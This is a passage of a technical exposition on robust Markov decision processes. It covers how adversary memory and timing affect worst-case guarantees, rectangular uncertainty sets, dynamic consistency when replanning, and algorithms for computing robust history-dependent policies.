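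Wald conceded that Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to do badly, and thought it only "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. But the theory is also useful to people who reject the worst-case criterion, because it identifies policies that nobody should use. With finitely many models, the separation argument applies to any return vector in C that no other policy beats in every model, and it gives a prior for which the policy is Bayes-optimal. So if a policy is not Bayes-optimal for any prior, some other policy has a higher return in every model. The best stationary policy in the two-model example is not Bayes-optimal for any prior, because the learning policy has a higher return in both models.

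## What the adversary may observe and when it may change the model

Every guarantee so far assumes a static adversary, who picks one model at the start and keeps it. But the transition probabilities of a real system can drift or respond to what the agent does. If the adversary may pick a new member of U in every period, "the infimum over models" no longer fully specifies the worst case. We also have to say what the adversary remembers and how much of the current period it has observed when it chooses.

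Wang and colleagues classify adversaries by memory, as they do policies. A Markov adversary may use a different model in each period but chooses it based only on the time and the current situation. A history-dependent adversary may also use all earlier states and actions. A Markov adversary can imitate a static one, and a history-dependent adversary can imitate both, so a policy's guarantee cannot rise as the adversary's memory grows.

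Within a period, the choice can come at three moments, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* treats separately:

1. After the state and the action. An action-aware adversary only has to pick next-state probabilities for the action that the agent has just taken.
2. After the state but before the action. A state-aware adversary has to fix the probabilities for every action in that state at once. It knows how likely the policy is to take each action, but not which one will come up.
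3. Before the state. A blind adversary knows the earlier states and actions, but commits to a whole table of transition probabilities without knowing the current state.

### How a changing adversary enlarges the set

In each period, an action-aware adversary uses only the row of the table P for the current state and action, and it can take the next row from another member of U. Constraints that tie different rows together therefore have no effect, so U can be replaced by its sa-rectangular extension, the set of all tables whose rows each come from some member of U, possibly a different member for each row. A state-aware adversary must take all rows for one state from the same member of U, but it can use different members for different states. The set of tables it can form this way is the s-rectangular extension of U. A set is sa-rectangular if it equals its own sa-rectangular extension, and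 s-rectangular if it equals its own s-rectangular extension.

An earlier example had two equally likely starting states, a and b, with values p and 1−p. A state-aware adversary sees the starting state, picks p = 0 in a and p = 1 in b, and lowers the return to 0. A blind adversary has to pick a single p without seeing the starting state, so the average return is 1/2 whichever p it picks.

Against a state-aware adversary with memory, some stationary policy is always optimal. The argument uses the robust Bellman equation

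v(s) = max over x of min over P in U of Σ x(a) Σ P(s,a,s′) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′) ],

where x is a probability distribution over actions, the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. (We take U to be compact, so that the minimum exists.) Only the rows out of s appear in the equation for v(s), so U and its s-rectangular extension lead to the same equation. It has exactly one solution, because discounting shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions by a factor of γ.

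Suppose first that the agent plays a maximising x in every state. Whatever the adversary picks, the expected current reward plus γ times the value of the next state is at least v(s). Applying this bound H times shows that the discounted sum of the first H rewards, plus γᴴ v(s_H), is at least v(s₀) in expectation. The last term vanishes as H grows, so this stationary policy guarantees an expected discounted return of at least v(s₀).

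The adversary can hold any policy, with or without memory, to a return of at most v(s₀). After each history, it can compute the action probabilities that the policy will use and choose the rows that are worst for them. The expected present reward plus the discounted next value is then at most v(s), and the same addition gives the bound on the return. Memory does not help the agent, because the adversary's past choices do not restrict its later ones.

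In the two-model example, only the transitions out of the start state are uncertain, so the set is already s-rectangular, and the equation gives 2.37 for γ = 0.9. Letting the adversary change the model cuts the best guarantee from 4.29 to 2.37, and the best policy tosses a fair coin on every trip. We can also get 2.37 without the equation, because the adversary could toss a coin of its own before each trip, which would turn the environment into the model p = 1/2, where every policy returns 2.37. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, drawing transition probabilities afresh in every period has the same effect as using their averages. The priors of the last section behaved differently because the adversary drew from them only once.

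Learning can now do harm. If the adversary uses p = 1 on the first trip and p = 0 afterwards, the learning policy that guaranteed a return of 4.29 against a static adversary settles on action 1, never reaches the good state again, and gets a return of 0.45.

An action-aware adversary is even stronger. The sa-rectangular extension of the two models contains a table in which both actions lead to the bad state, so the best guarantee is 0. Randomising between the actions does not help, because the adversary sees which one is drawn.

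If U is already sa-rectangular, these distinctions make no difference. Iyengar showed that a stationary policy then has the same worst-case value against static and changing adversaries. The timing of the adversary's choice doesn't matter either. If U is only s-rectangular, a blind adversary is as strong as a state-aware one, because it can choose separately for each state in advance. These results assume that the agent sees the state. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* that static and changing adversaries can lead to different optimal values when the agent receives only partial observations.

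### Choosing before the state is known

When U is not s-rectangular, a blind adversary can do better by changing the model than by keeping any one member of U. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows this with two states and a single action. The process starts in the first state and earns 1 whenever it stays and 0 whenever it moves. Model A sends both states to the first state, model B sends both to the second, and U contains A, B and all their mixtures.

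Under a fixed mixture that gives A the weight λ, the next state is always the first one with probability λ. The process stays put with probability λ in period 0 and with probability λ² + (1−λ)² in every later period, so its return is

λ + [γ/(1−γ)] × [λ² + (1−λ)²].

For γ = 0.9, this is 10 under model A, 9 under model B and 4.99 under the worst mixture, λ = 17/36. But an adversary that uses B in even periods and A in odd periods makes the state change every period, so the return is 0. The adversary does not need to see the state to do this, since it can deduce the state from its own last choice.

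In general it cannot deduce the state, and then it faces a partially observed problem. When it picks the model for period t, it knows the previous state and action and the model it used, so it knows how likely each current state is. Call this distribution the belief b. If the agent follows a stationary policy π, the lowest return that the adversary can force satisfies

w(b) = min over P in U of Σ b(s) Σ π(s,a) [ Σ P(s,a,s′) r(s,a,s′) + γ w(P(s,a)) ].

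The row P(s,a) appears inside w because it is the adversary's next belief. By then the adversary will have learned s and a, but not the state that follows. The equation has exactly one continuous solution, and the adversary has a best response that depends only on the belief. The drawback is that beliefs form a continuum, whereas the original process has finitely many states.

In the two-state example, the solution is w(b) = min(b(1), b(2)), where b(1) and b(2) are the probabilities of the two states. If the process starts in either state with probability 1/2, it has a 1/2 chance of staying there whatever the adversary chooses first. After that, the adversary knows the state and allows no further reward, so the return is 1/2. If the adversary could observe the state from the start, the return would be 0.

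The agent may want to change its behaviour as the adversary's knowledge changes. In another example from the same notes, with γ = 1/2, the agent wants to get from a state s₀ to a goal worth 1, and the model determines which of two actions works. The process starts in s₀ or in a second state s₁, with equal probability. Under one model, only action 1 works in s₀, and s₁ leads to a dead end. Under the other, only action 2 works in s₀, but the process moves from s₁ to s₀, which gives the agent a second chance. In period 0 the adversary does not know the state, so it must weigh these effects, and the agent should play action 1 with probability 5/8. If the process reaches s₀ in period 1, the adversary knows it, and the agent should play each action with probability 1/2. This policy guarantees 5/16, while the best stationary policy, which has to use the same probability in both periods, guarantees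 3/10. The agent gains by keeping track of what the adversary knows, even though it has learned nothing about the adversary's next choice.

### Where the robust Bellman equation gives the right value

Most algorithms in robust reinforcement learning solve the robust Bellman equation, so it matters for which adversaries its solution equals the robust optimal value. Wang and colleagues settle this for 36 combinations, pairing history-dependent, Markov and stationary policies with history-dependent, Markov and static adversaries in four settings. If the agent may not randomise, the equation takes its maximum over single actions. Its solution is the robust optimal value in 31 of the 36 cases.

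| Setting | Static adversary | Markov adversary | History-dependent adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular set | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Convex s-rectangular set, agent may randomise | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Non-convex s-rectangular set, agent may randomise | Fails for history-dependent and Markov policies | Holds | Holds |
| s-rectangular set, agent may not randomise | Fails for history-dependent and Markov policies | Fails for history-dependent policies | Holds |

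The equation's solution never exceeds the max-min value. Stationary policies can guarantee the solution, or come arbitrarily close to it, even against an adversary with full memory, and a weaker adversary cannot lower the value. The solution equals the max-min value whenever the adversary remembers at least as much as the policy, which covers 24 of the cases.

In the other 12, the policy has more memory than the adversary, and the outcome depends on whether that memory lets it learn anything useful. It does not for sa-rectangular sets, or for convex sets with a randomising agent. In both cases, the max-min and min-max values are equal (a property known as strong duality), so some fixed table limits every policy to the solution of the equation, exactly or to within an arbitrarily small margin. The agent could do no better even if it knew this table, so it has no reason to look for it.

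A Markov adversary facing a randomising agent with memory requires a different argument. The adversary cannot remember the history, but it knows the policy and its own earlier choices, so it can calculate the policy's average action probabilities in a given state at a given time and respond to those. An average of action distributions is itself an action distribution, so the equation already covers it. This step fails if the agent may not randomise, because the average of "action 1 after some histories" and "action 2 after others" is a random choice, which the equation for deterministic policies excludes.

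### Two failures in detail

The two-model example is one of the five failures. The equation gives 2.37, while a policy with memory guarantees 4.29 against a static adversary. A Markov policy can also guarantee more than the equation gives, as in the earlier example with a waiting state, γ = 0.8, a good state worth 3 and a bad state worth 0. There, action 1 always prolongs the wait in the first model and always ends it in the second.

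If waiting is worth 1, an agent who plays action 1 with probability x has an expected next value of x + 2(1−x) = 2 − x in the first model and 1.5x + 0.5(1−x) = 0.5 + x in the second. The smaller of the two is largest at x = 3/4, where both equal 1.25. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, a waiting value of 1 solves the equation.

Wang and colleagues compare this with a policy that plays action 1 in period 0, action 2 in period 1, and the mixture x = 3/4 from then on. This policy returns more than 1 in both models. It returns 1.2 in the second model, as does the simplified version described earlier. In the first model, the process is still waiting in period 1, and action 2 then gives it an even chance of reaching the good state or waiting longer. That is worth 0.8 × (3+1)/2 = 1.6, which one more period of discounting reduces to 1.28. (The article prints 1.44, but its own steps multiply 0.8 by 1.6.)

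The equation does not capture this because it assigns waiting a value of 1 in every period, as if the adversary could always choose again. A static adversary who has used the first model to keep the process waiting must keep that model when the agent takes action 2. An adversary who can switch to the second model in period 1 limits the same policy's value to 0.8 × 0.8 × ½ = 0.32.

The three failures with deterministic policies all occur in the earlier environment where a random first state precedes a version of the two-model example. There, the rewards are 1 and −1, and p can take any value from 0 to 1. For γ = 0.9, the solution of the equation is −3.84, which is the value a deterministic stationary policy guarantees.

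Against a static adversary, a deterministic Markov policy can alternate between the two actions. Whatever p is, the expected rewards of successive trips have opposite signs and nearly cancel. The worst return is −γ³/(1+γ²) = −0.40. A history-dependent policy can do the same, so the equation fails for both classes.

A Markov adversary defeats this plan by alternating as well. But the policy that chooses its action based on the first state still returns 0, because on each trip the adversary knows only the time and the current state. An adversary must also remember the first state to force the return down to −3.84.

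### Which adversary fits which situation

Whether the adversary should see the action depends on whether the environment could respond to it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a shop that orders stock. An action-aware adversary could make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, even though customers do not know what the shop has ordered. A state-aware adversary is more plausible there, and the resulting policy is less cautious. Wang and colleagues make the same point in their article on continuous state spaces, using a workshop that produces to order, where the arrival of the next job does not depend on how fast the current one is processed. An action-aware adversary can make sense in investment, since a market may react to the investor's own trades. At a road junction, turning left and turning right lead a self-driving car into different streets, so there is little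 reason to link the uncertainties about the two turns.

The right kind of memory depends on the source of the uncertainty. Bovy and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, which calls for a static adversary. Wind changes during the flight, so the adversary should be free to change its choice too. Some cases fall in between. A city that plans to monitor no-fly zones has not yet settled how likely it is to catch the drone, but will have to at some point. Bovy and colleagues use the term "stickiness" for the rule that governs when a choice becomes permanent.

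History-dependent adversaries are useful when the model's state omits a variable that influences the transitions. The same state and action can then have different consequences after different histories, even though the full system is Markov. Opponents who learn have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues describe a bidding program that trains in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, then competes in ones where the winner pays its own bid. Its competitors may adapt to its past bids. Modelling how they learn could be prohibitively complex, and a history-dependent adversary offers a conservative substitute.

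The equation works when the adversary may change the model, and that alone can make such an adversary a tempting choice. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows how large the computational difference can be. Suppose an agent faces a series of decisions with stakes of 3, 5 and 8, and one of two models applies throughout. In one model, action 1 loses the stake and action 2 loses nothing; in the other, the reverse holds. A deterministic Markov policy divides the stakes into two groups, and its worst-case loss is the larger of the two sums. The best division here is 8 against 3 and 5. With a long list of stakes, finding the best policy would settle whether the list splits into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-hard problem. Tossing a fair coin at each decision would avoid this difficulty, but Li also constructs a version with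 an extra loss that a policy can escape only by not randomising, and that problem is NP-hard too.

In the original version, the coin toss is optimal against an adversary who can change models before each decision, with an expected cost of 8. But if the model is fixed and the agent may use its memory, the first outcome reveals which action is free. The agent can then toss a coin once and avoid every later stake, for an expected cost of 1.5.

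## Whether the best plan stays best as observations arrive

So far the agent has followed a policy chosen before the first period. Suppose it instead searches again after each observation for the plan with the best worst case. If it knows the model, it has no reason to switch plans, because the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from every state the process reaches. With an uncertainty set, the agent may want to abandon its plan, and doing so can lose the plan's worst-case guarantee.

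For a history h, let R_h(π,P) be the expected discounted sum of the rewards after h when policy π runs in model P. The pessimistic value after h is

W_h(π) = inf over P in U_h of R_h(π,P),

where U_h contains the models that the agent still considers. Its size depends on how the agent updates U.

### Updating a set of models

The simplest rule is to keep every model. In the two-model example, this makes learning impossible. Each time the agent returns to the start state, it faces the original problem again and tosses a fair coin, because the best plan for that problem begins with one. For γ = 0.9 it earns 2.37 in both models, although each of its plans would have guaranteed 4.29 if carried out.

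Bayes' rule eliminates the wrong model after the first trip, and replanning then confirms the original plan. In general, though, a model with a fixed transition table has the same transition probabilities after every history, so the rule removes only models that gave the observed history probability 0. In the noisy version of the example, where either action can lead to either state, both models always stay in the set. An agent that replans with both, and starts each plan with a fair coin flip, again never learns. Using a set of priors over the two models does not help if the set contains every possible prior, because updating each prior produces the same set again.

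A third option is to discard models that the evidence makes implausible. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) describes a strict version, maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the models that gave the observation the highest probability. In the noisy example, this reproduces the optimal policy described earlier. But one misleading trip drops the true model until later evidence restores it, so the worst case over U_h is no longer a safe lower bound.

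Updating can also make an agent less certain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) repeats an example in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the chance that the second lands heads is 1/2. After the first toss, whatever its outcome, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1. A bet that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads therefore has a worst-case value of 1/2 before the first toss and 0 after it. According to the article, for some sets of probabilities and some decisions, the rule with the best worst-case value is to ignore the observation.

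### A plan that the agent wants to abandon

No choice among these updating rules prevents the conflict in an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, because the observation carries no information about the model. The process starts in s₀ or s₁ with probability 1/2 each. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward counts. The same unknown p, anywhere from 0 to 1, governs both states:

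| State | Expected reward of action 1 | Expected reward of action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 1 − p | −1 |
| s₁ | 0 | 2p − 1 |

In s₀ the agent should play action 1. Let y be the probability of action 1 in s₁. Before the agent sees the starting state, its expected reward is

½(1−p) + ½(1−y)(2p−1).

The expected reward is y/2 for p = 0 and (1−y)/2 for p = 1, and it changes linearly in between. The guarantee is therefore ½ min(y, 1−y), which is highest at y = 1/2, where the expected reward is 1/4 for every p. Action 2 in s₁ does better when p is high, but a high p is unfavourable in s₀, and playing action 2 half the time makes the two effects cancel exactly.

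Now suppose that the agent sees s₁ and replans. Every model gave this state probability 1/2, so all three updating rules leave U unchanged. The expected reward is now (1−y)(2p−1), and its worst case is −(1−y), at p = 0. The original plan has a worst case of −1/2, while playing action 1 for certain guarantees 0, so the agent switches to action 1. But before the observation, a plan that always makes this switch in s₁ has an expected reward of ½(1−p), so it guarantees 0 instead of the original plan's 1/4.

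Economists would say that this agent violates dynamic consistency. In the version used in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002), if two plans agree up to the present and one is at least as good as the other after every possible next observation, it must also be at least as good now. Here, the certain action is better after s₁ and equally good after s₀, but it is worse before the observation.

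### Why no policy may be best for every starting distribution

With the same numbers, no policy is uniformly optimal. If the process is sure to start in s₁, an optimal policy must play action 1 there with probability 1. If both starting states are equally likely, it must play action 1 in s₁ with probability 1/2. A policy can respond to the starting state but not to the distribution from which that state was drawn. Memory does not help, because the decision comes in the first period.

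If the starting state is certain, a single policy is optimal whichever state that is. It observes the first state s, then follows a policy that is optimal when the process starts in s. In the example, this policy plays action 1 in both states, as the replanner does, and guarantees only 0 when the start is random.

The difficulty remains if we add a known first state that leads to s₀ or s₁ with equal probability, as in the earlier example with states a and b. If the process ends after the agent's decision and γ = 0.9, the best plan guarantees a value of 0.225, but the agent still prefers to abandon it on reaching s₁.

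*Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that, for compact convex sets of models with at least two states and two actions, a uniformly optimal policy exists for every reward function and discount factor if and only if the set is s-rectangular. If the set is not s-rectangular, some rewards make the worst model for a random start differ from the worst model for a start in a particular state. The proof chooses these rewards so that a uniformly optimal policy would have to mix all actions in that state and make them equally good in both models, which is impossible. A particular problem with a non-rectangular set may still have a uniformly optimal policy, since the theorem concerns all reward functions at once.

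### How rectangular sets remove the conflict

In an s-rectangular set, the adversary may choose separate values of p for s₀ and s₁. The worst case of the average is then the average of the worst cases:

½ × 0 + ½ × [−(1−y)] = −(1−y)/2.

The best plan is now y = 1 both before and after the agent sees s₁. The agent no longer has a reason to switch, but only because hedging does not improve the worst case over the enlarged set. If one p governs both states, the agent has given up a guarantee of 1/4.

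Epstein and Schneider studied agents that have a set of priors over whole sequences of events and judge plans by their worst case after every observation. They proved in general that such an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the next observation with other members' probabilities for what follows. In multistage robust optimisation, Shapiro (*Rectangular sets of probability measures*, 2014) instead defines rectangularity as the property that lets one decompose the problem step by step.

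Even then, only some of the best plans are sure to stay best when the agent replans. Suppose the adversary chooses whether the next state is A, worth 0, or B, where one action earns 1 and the other earns 2. Every plan has a worst case of 0, so all are equally good by this measure, including one that chooses the worse action in B. On reaching B, the agent will want to change that plan, and it loses nothing by doing so. This kind of inconsistency can arise when improving a plan in one contingency leaves its overall worst case unchanged. Shapiro and Xin (2017) study it in stock control in *Time inconsistency of optimal policies of distributionally robust inventory models*.

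Rectangularity is also not always necessary. In an example from *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014), the agent sees a fair coin toss and then makes a decision whose loss depends on an unknown Y, which is always 0 in one model and always 1 in the other. These two models do not form a rectangular set, but replanning causes no conflict for any loss function. The agent faces the same problem after heads as after tails, so it has no reason to hedge between the two outcomes.

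Making a set rectangular may require adding models that the agent has reason to exclude. Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information*, show that a consistent agent might select priors outside the objective information it was given. Epstein and Schneider defend enlarging the set by distinguishing the probability laws an agent thinks possible from the set it uses to evaluate plans. On their view, the set used for evaluation also reflects the agent's reasoning by backward induction. That explains the enlargement, but the forgone 1/4 is still a loss to anyone who wants the best guarantee over the original set.

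### Is the inconsistency a defect of worst-case reasoning?

Much of the dispute concerns a variant of Daniel Ellsberg's urn thought experiment. The urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent bets on black or red. A correct bet pays 10, and a yellow ball pays 10 whatever the bet. Betting on red guarantees an expected payoff of 6.67, while betting on black guarantees only 3.33. If the agent then learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance of red could be anything from 0 to 2/3, while the chance of black is at least 1/3, so an agent that updates each prior by Bayes' rule now prefers black.

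Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that such behaviour counts against aversion to unknown probabilities itself. Their earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), examines the possible ways out:

- An agent that does not foresee its switch might pay a small fee for the chance to bet on red, then bet on black. It ends up with the black bet minus the fee, when it could have had the same bet for free.
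- An agent that foresees the switch would rather not learn whether the ball is yellow. In this example, it would pay up to 3.33 to remain ignorant.
- An agent that sticks to its plan can become sensitive to sunk costs. Suppose that the payment of 10 on yellow must be bought in advance. At a price of 3, the agent buys it and later bets on red. At a price of 4, it does not buy and later bets on black. Yet once it knows that the ball is not yellow, the earlier purchase has no bearing on either bet.
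- Rectangularity depends on what the agent will observe. The set is rectangular if the agent learns whether the ball is black, but not if it learns whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover both cases.

Enlarging the set until it is rectangular would lower the guarantee of the red bet from 6.67 to 0, so the agent would choose black from the start. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback in a similar urn example. They regard it as unusual, because models in finance and macroeconomics often describe uncertainty one step at a time, which makes the set rectangular without enlarging it.

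Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that the alleged absurdities arise because a theory can fully satisfy any two of three attractive properties, but not all three. The properties are allowing any attitude to unknown probabilities, dynamic consistency, and consequentialism, which means that only what can still happen affects a choice. Siniscalchi agrees that paying for a dominated option is irrational, but not that an agent who foresees its switch dislikes information. Such an agent avoids the news about yellow because the news comes with a loss of control over its later choice.

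A variant of the urn separates these effects. Without information, the agent must choose between a bet on black or yellow, which guarantees 3.33, and a bet on red alone, which guarantees 0. If it learns whether the ball is yellow and can commit in advance, it can bet on yellow when the ball is yellow and on red otherwise, which guarantees 6.67. If it cannot commit, it will choose black over red when the ball is not yellow, and its guarantee is 3.33 again. The information therefore raises the guarantee by 3.33, but the agent loses all of that gain if it cannot commit. An agent that can commit never loses by learning more, since its plan can ignore the information.

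Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, accepts part of the criticism but argues that rational choice should aim at robustness, which depends on context and can legitimately violate standard consistency conditions. In an experiment with a similar urn, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues found that most subjects who were averse to unknown probabilities satisfied consequentialism (*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*).

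### Committing to the original policy

A program can easily commit to its original policy by carrying it out without solving the problem again. An agent that replans needs an updating rule that preserves the original plan.

Hanany and Klibanoff construct such rules by applying Bayes' rule to only some of the priors. In the urn, after learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent drops all priors that give red a probability below 1/6. The worst cases of red and black are then equal, so red remains optimal. But the updated set depends on the decision problem. Hanany and Klibanoff show this with a narrower range for red, from 1/4 to 5/12, prizes of 1, and a third bet that pays 19/36 on either black or red. If yellow pays nothing, the original plan stays optimal only if every remaining prior, once updated, gives black a probability of at least 19/36. If yellow pays 1, that probability must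 be at most 17/36, so no single updated set works for both problems.

Another method keeps track of what the plan would have earned elsewhere. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that attach a scale λ and an offset b to each probability distribution, and evaluate future rewards by λ times their expectation plus b. The offset carries forward the value of branches that the observations have ruled out. In the example with s₀ and s₁, each p has a scale of 1/2 after the agent sees s₁, and an offset of ½(1−p) for the reward that action 1 would have earned in s₀. The agent then maximises the worst case of

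½(1−p) + ½(1−y)(2p−1),

which is the original objective, so it again chooses y = 1/2.

The minimax theorem suggests a third method, replanning with a least favourable prior instead of the whole set. In this example, p averages 1/2 under such a prior, so both actions in s₁ have an expected reward of 0. The agent is then indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing either action directly, so replanning gives it no reason to abandon the toss. The prior also depends on the rewards and the starting distribution.

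Whether it makes sense to commit to the original plan depends on what the guarantee is for. Suppose that 1,000 devices run the same program once each, share the same unknown p and cannot communicate. About half start in each state. Their average total reward is 250 under the original plan, whatever p is, but 500(1−p) if each device replans, which is 0 when p = 1. The original plan protects their owner because rewards from devices that start in one state offset losses from those that start in the other. If there is only one device and it has already started in s₁, no reward from s₀ can offset a loss. The case for commitment then depends on the value of having adopted the policy before the start, and someone who cares only about the worst case from now on has a reason to switch.

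## Computing robust policies that use history

A fast general method for finding an optimal history-dependent policy is unlikely to exist. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that, even with only two models, finding a history-dependent policy that maximises the lower of the two returns is NP-hard. Maximising the equally weighted average of the returns is also NP-hard, so the problem stays hard even if the prior is known. But if the models differ only in rewards that the agent never sees, a linear program finds an optimal policy.

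Trying every policy becomes impractical after only a few periods. With two states and two actions, there are 2 possible histories in period 0, 8 in period 1 and 32 in period 2. A deterministic policy for three periods makes one choice for each of these 42 histories, so there are 2⁴², or 4.4 trillion, such policies. Many of them differ only in what they would do after actions they never take. Without these duplicates, and with a known first state, there are 128 policies for three periods, 32,768 for four and 2.1 billion for five.

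Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) study how hard such problems are over a finite horizon in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*. (In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent sees only signals about the state.) Given a finite list of fully observed models, deciding whether some history-dependent policy guarantees a given total reward is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable with storage that grows polynomially with the input. If all transitions are deterministic, as in the two-model example, the problem is in NP, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly.

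The problem stays hard even when the policy's memory is limited. For Markov policies, Bovy and colleagues show that it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. With a single partially observed model, some deterministic policy is the best of those that use only the time and the latest observation, so one can guess it and check it. With several models, the best policy may have to randomise, possibly with irrational probabilities as in an earlier example, so this method no longer works.

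### Alternating between priors and best responses

The minimax theorem suggests looking for a least favourable prior and a robust policy together:

1. Pick a prior w over the models and compute a best response, a policy with the highest average return B(w). Record its return in each model.
2. Find the lottery over all recorded policies that has the highest guarantee. This is a linear program: choose probabilities λ₁, λ₂, … and a number v so that v is as large as possible and Σ λₖ R(πₖ,Pᵢ) ≥ v for every model Pᵢ. Its dual solution is the prior that is worst for the recorded policies.
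3. Return to the first step with that prior.

The lottery's guarantee is a lower bound on the robust optimal value, and every B(w) is an upper bound. The procedure stops when the lower bound and an upper bound are equal or close enough. In a finite-horizon problem it must stop, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and each round either makes the bounds equal or adds a new policy.

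In the two-model example, let w be the probability of p = 1 and start with w = 0.8:

| Round | Prior w | Best response | Return if p = 1 | Return if p = 0 | Best guarantee so far | Lowest B(w) so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | Tries action 1, then learns | 4.74 | 3.84 | 3.84 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 0 | Tries action 2, then learns | 3.84 | 4.74 | 4.29 | 4.56 |

After the first round, the only recorded policy does worst if p = 0, so the new prior puts all its weight on p = 0. After the second round, the best lottery picks each policy with probability 1/2, and the new prior is w = 1/2. Since B(1/2) = 4.29, the bounds are equal. The mixing formula given earlier turns the lottery into a single history-dependent policy.

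The second round depended on a lucky tie-break. If p = 0 is certain, "always action 2" is also a best response, but it earns nothing if p = 1. Had the procedure added that policy instead, the best guarantee after two rounds would have been only 3.98, and it would have needed a third round. Giving every model a small positive weight avoids such ties. The procedure must also keep the old policies. An agent that replaced its policy with a best response to the latest worst model could switch between "always action 1" and "always action 2" forever, with a guarantee of 0 each time.

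Computing the best response takes most of the effort because the model is hidden from the agent. If the physical state is also hidden, observations help the agent refine its estimate of the state and rule out incompatible models, two uses that *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) distinguishes.

In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) let the adversary choose the initial belief about the hidden state and combine standard POMDP methods with linear programming. The exact method builds plans backwards, one period at a time, and stores each plan's value in every hidden state. It can discard a plan if another is at least as good in every hidden state, but the number of plans may still grow as fast as in the count above. The approximate method explores only beliefs that the agent can reach from the current prior. It keeps an upper and a lower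 bound on the value and searches where they are furthest apart. With such a solver, we should use its upper bound in place of B(w), because the value of a suboptimal response is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

### Following the gradient with stationary policies

A cheaper approach improves a single policy in small steps. Each step first finds the worst model for the current policy, then shifts the action probabilities in the direction that raises the return in that model fastest. For a stationary policy, the return rises with the probability of action a in state s at the rate

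n(s) × Q(s,a),

where n(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s and Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking a there. Both refer to the worst model. If p = 1 in the two-model example, the start state has 1/(1−0.81) = 5.26 discounted visits, and action 1 is worth 0.9 more there than action 2. Moving probability from action 2 to action 1 therefore raises the return at the rate 5.26 × 0.9 = 4.74, which matches the formula 4.74x.

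The worst model can change from one step to the next. At x = 0.51 the worst model is p = 0, so the step lowers x. With a step size of 0.01, x falls to 0.463, where the worst model is p = 1, and the guarantee drops from 2.32 to 2.19. The steps must therefore shrink over time.

An earlier heuristic put worst-case values into the ordinary gradient formula. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, report the objection that this ignores how the worst model depends on the policy. The resulting updates are not gradients of the worst-case return, and they are not guaranteed to converge.

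Unlike value iteration, which applies the robust Bellman equation over and over until the values settle, gradient steps do not require a rectangular set. They only require a way to find the worst model, though finding it is NP-hard for some sets. The main loss comes from the restriction to stationary policies. In the two-model example, the steps lead to x = 1/2 and a guarantee of 2.37, 55% of what a policy with memory can guarantee.

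A stationary policy is easier to store, explain and check than one that uses history. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) exclude memory for this reason. A history-dependent policy could infer the model and then branch, so one approved policy might contain many. They assume that someone identifies the model just before the start, as when a rescue team inspects a disaster area, and ask how many deterministic stationary policies to prepare. Even for one policy, minimising the largest regret is NP-hard. In their experiments, adding a second policy always reduced the largest regret more than adding any later policy, often to nearly zero. This suggests that an agent that must identify the model itself may also need only a few modes of behaviour, though it would have to spend time finding out which to use.

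### Adding a few memory states

A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed number of memory nodes. In each period, the current node and observation determine the action probabilities and the next node. Two nodes are enough for the two-model example. The controller plays action 1 in node 1 and action 2 in node 2. It stays in the same node after reaching the good state and switches nodes after reaching the bad one. This controller guarantees 4.29, the robust optimal value, if a coin toss picks the starting node, but only 3.84 if the starting node is fixed.

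A controller is a stationary policy on state-node pairs, so the same gradient formula applies, with the memory updates as additional probabilities to adjust. The nodes must start with different instructions, because if they are all identical, changing the memory updates does not affect the return and the gradient with respect to those updates is zero.

Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, use this approach for large finite sets of partially observed models. Their algorithm chooses the number of nodes by solving a small sample of the models, because no algorithm can find the best number in general. It then computes the exact worst model for the current controller, takes ten gradient steps in that model and repeats until time runs out. The search for the worst model groups models that agree on what an action does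 in a given state, which avoids evaluating each one separately, but it still takes up to 75% of the computing time. Since the guarantee can fall from one step to the next, the algorithm returns the best controller it has found, which may not be the best possible.

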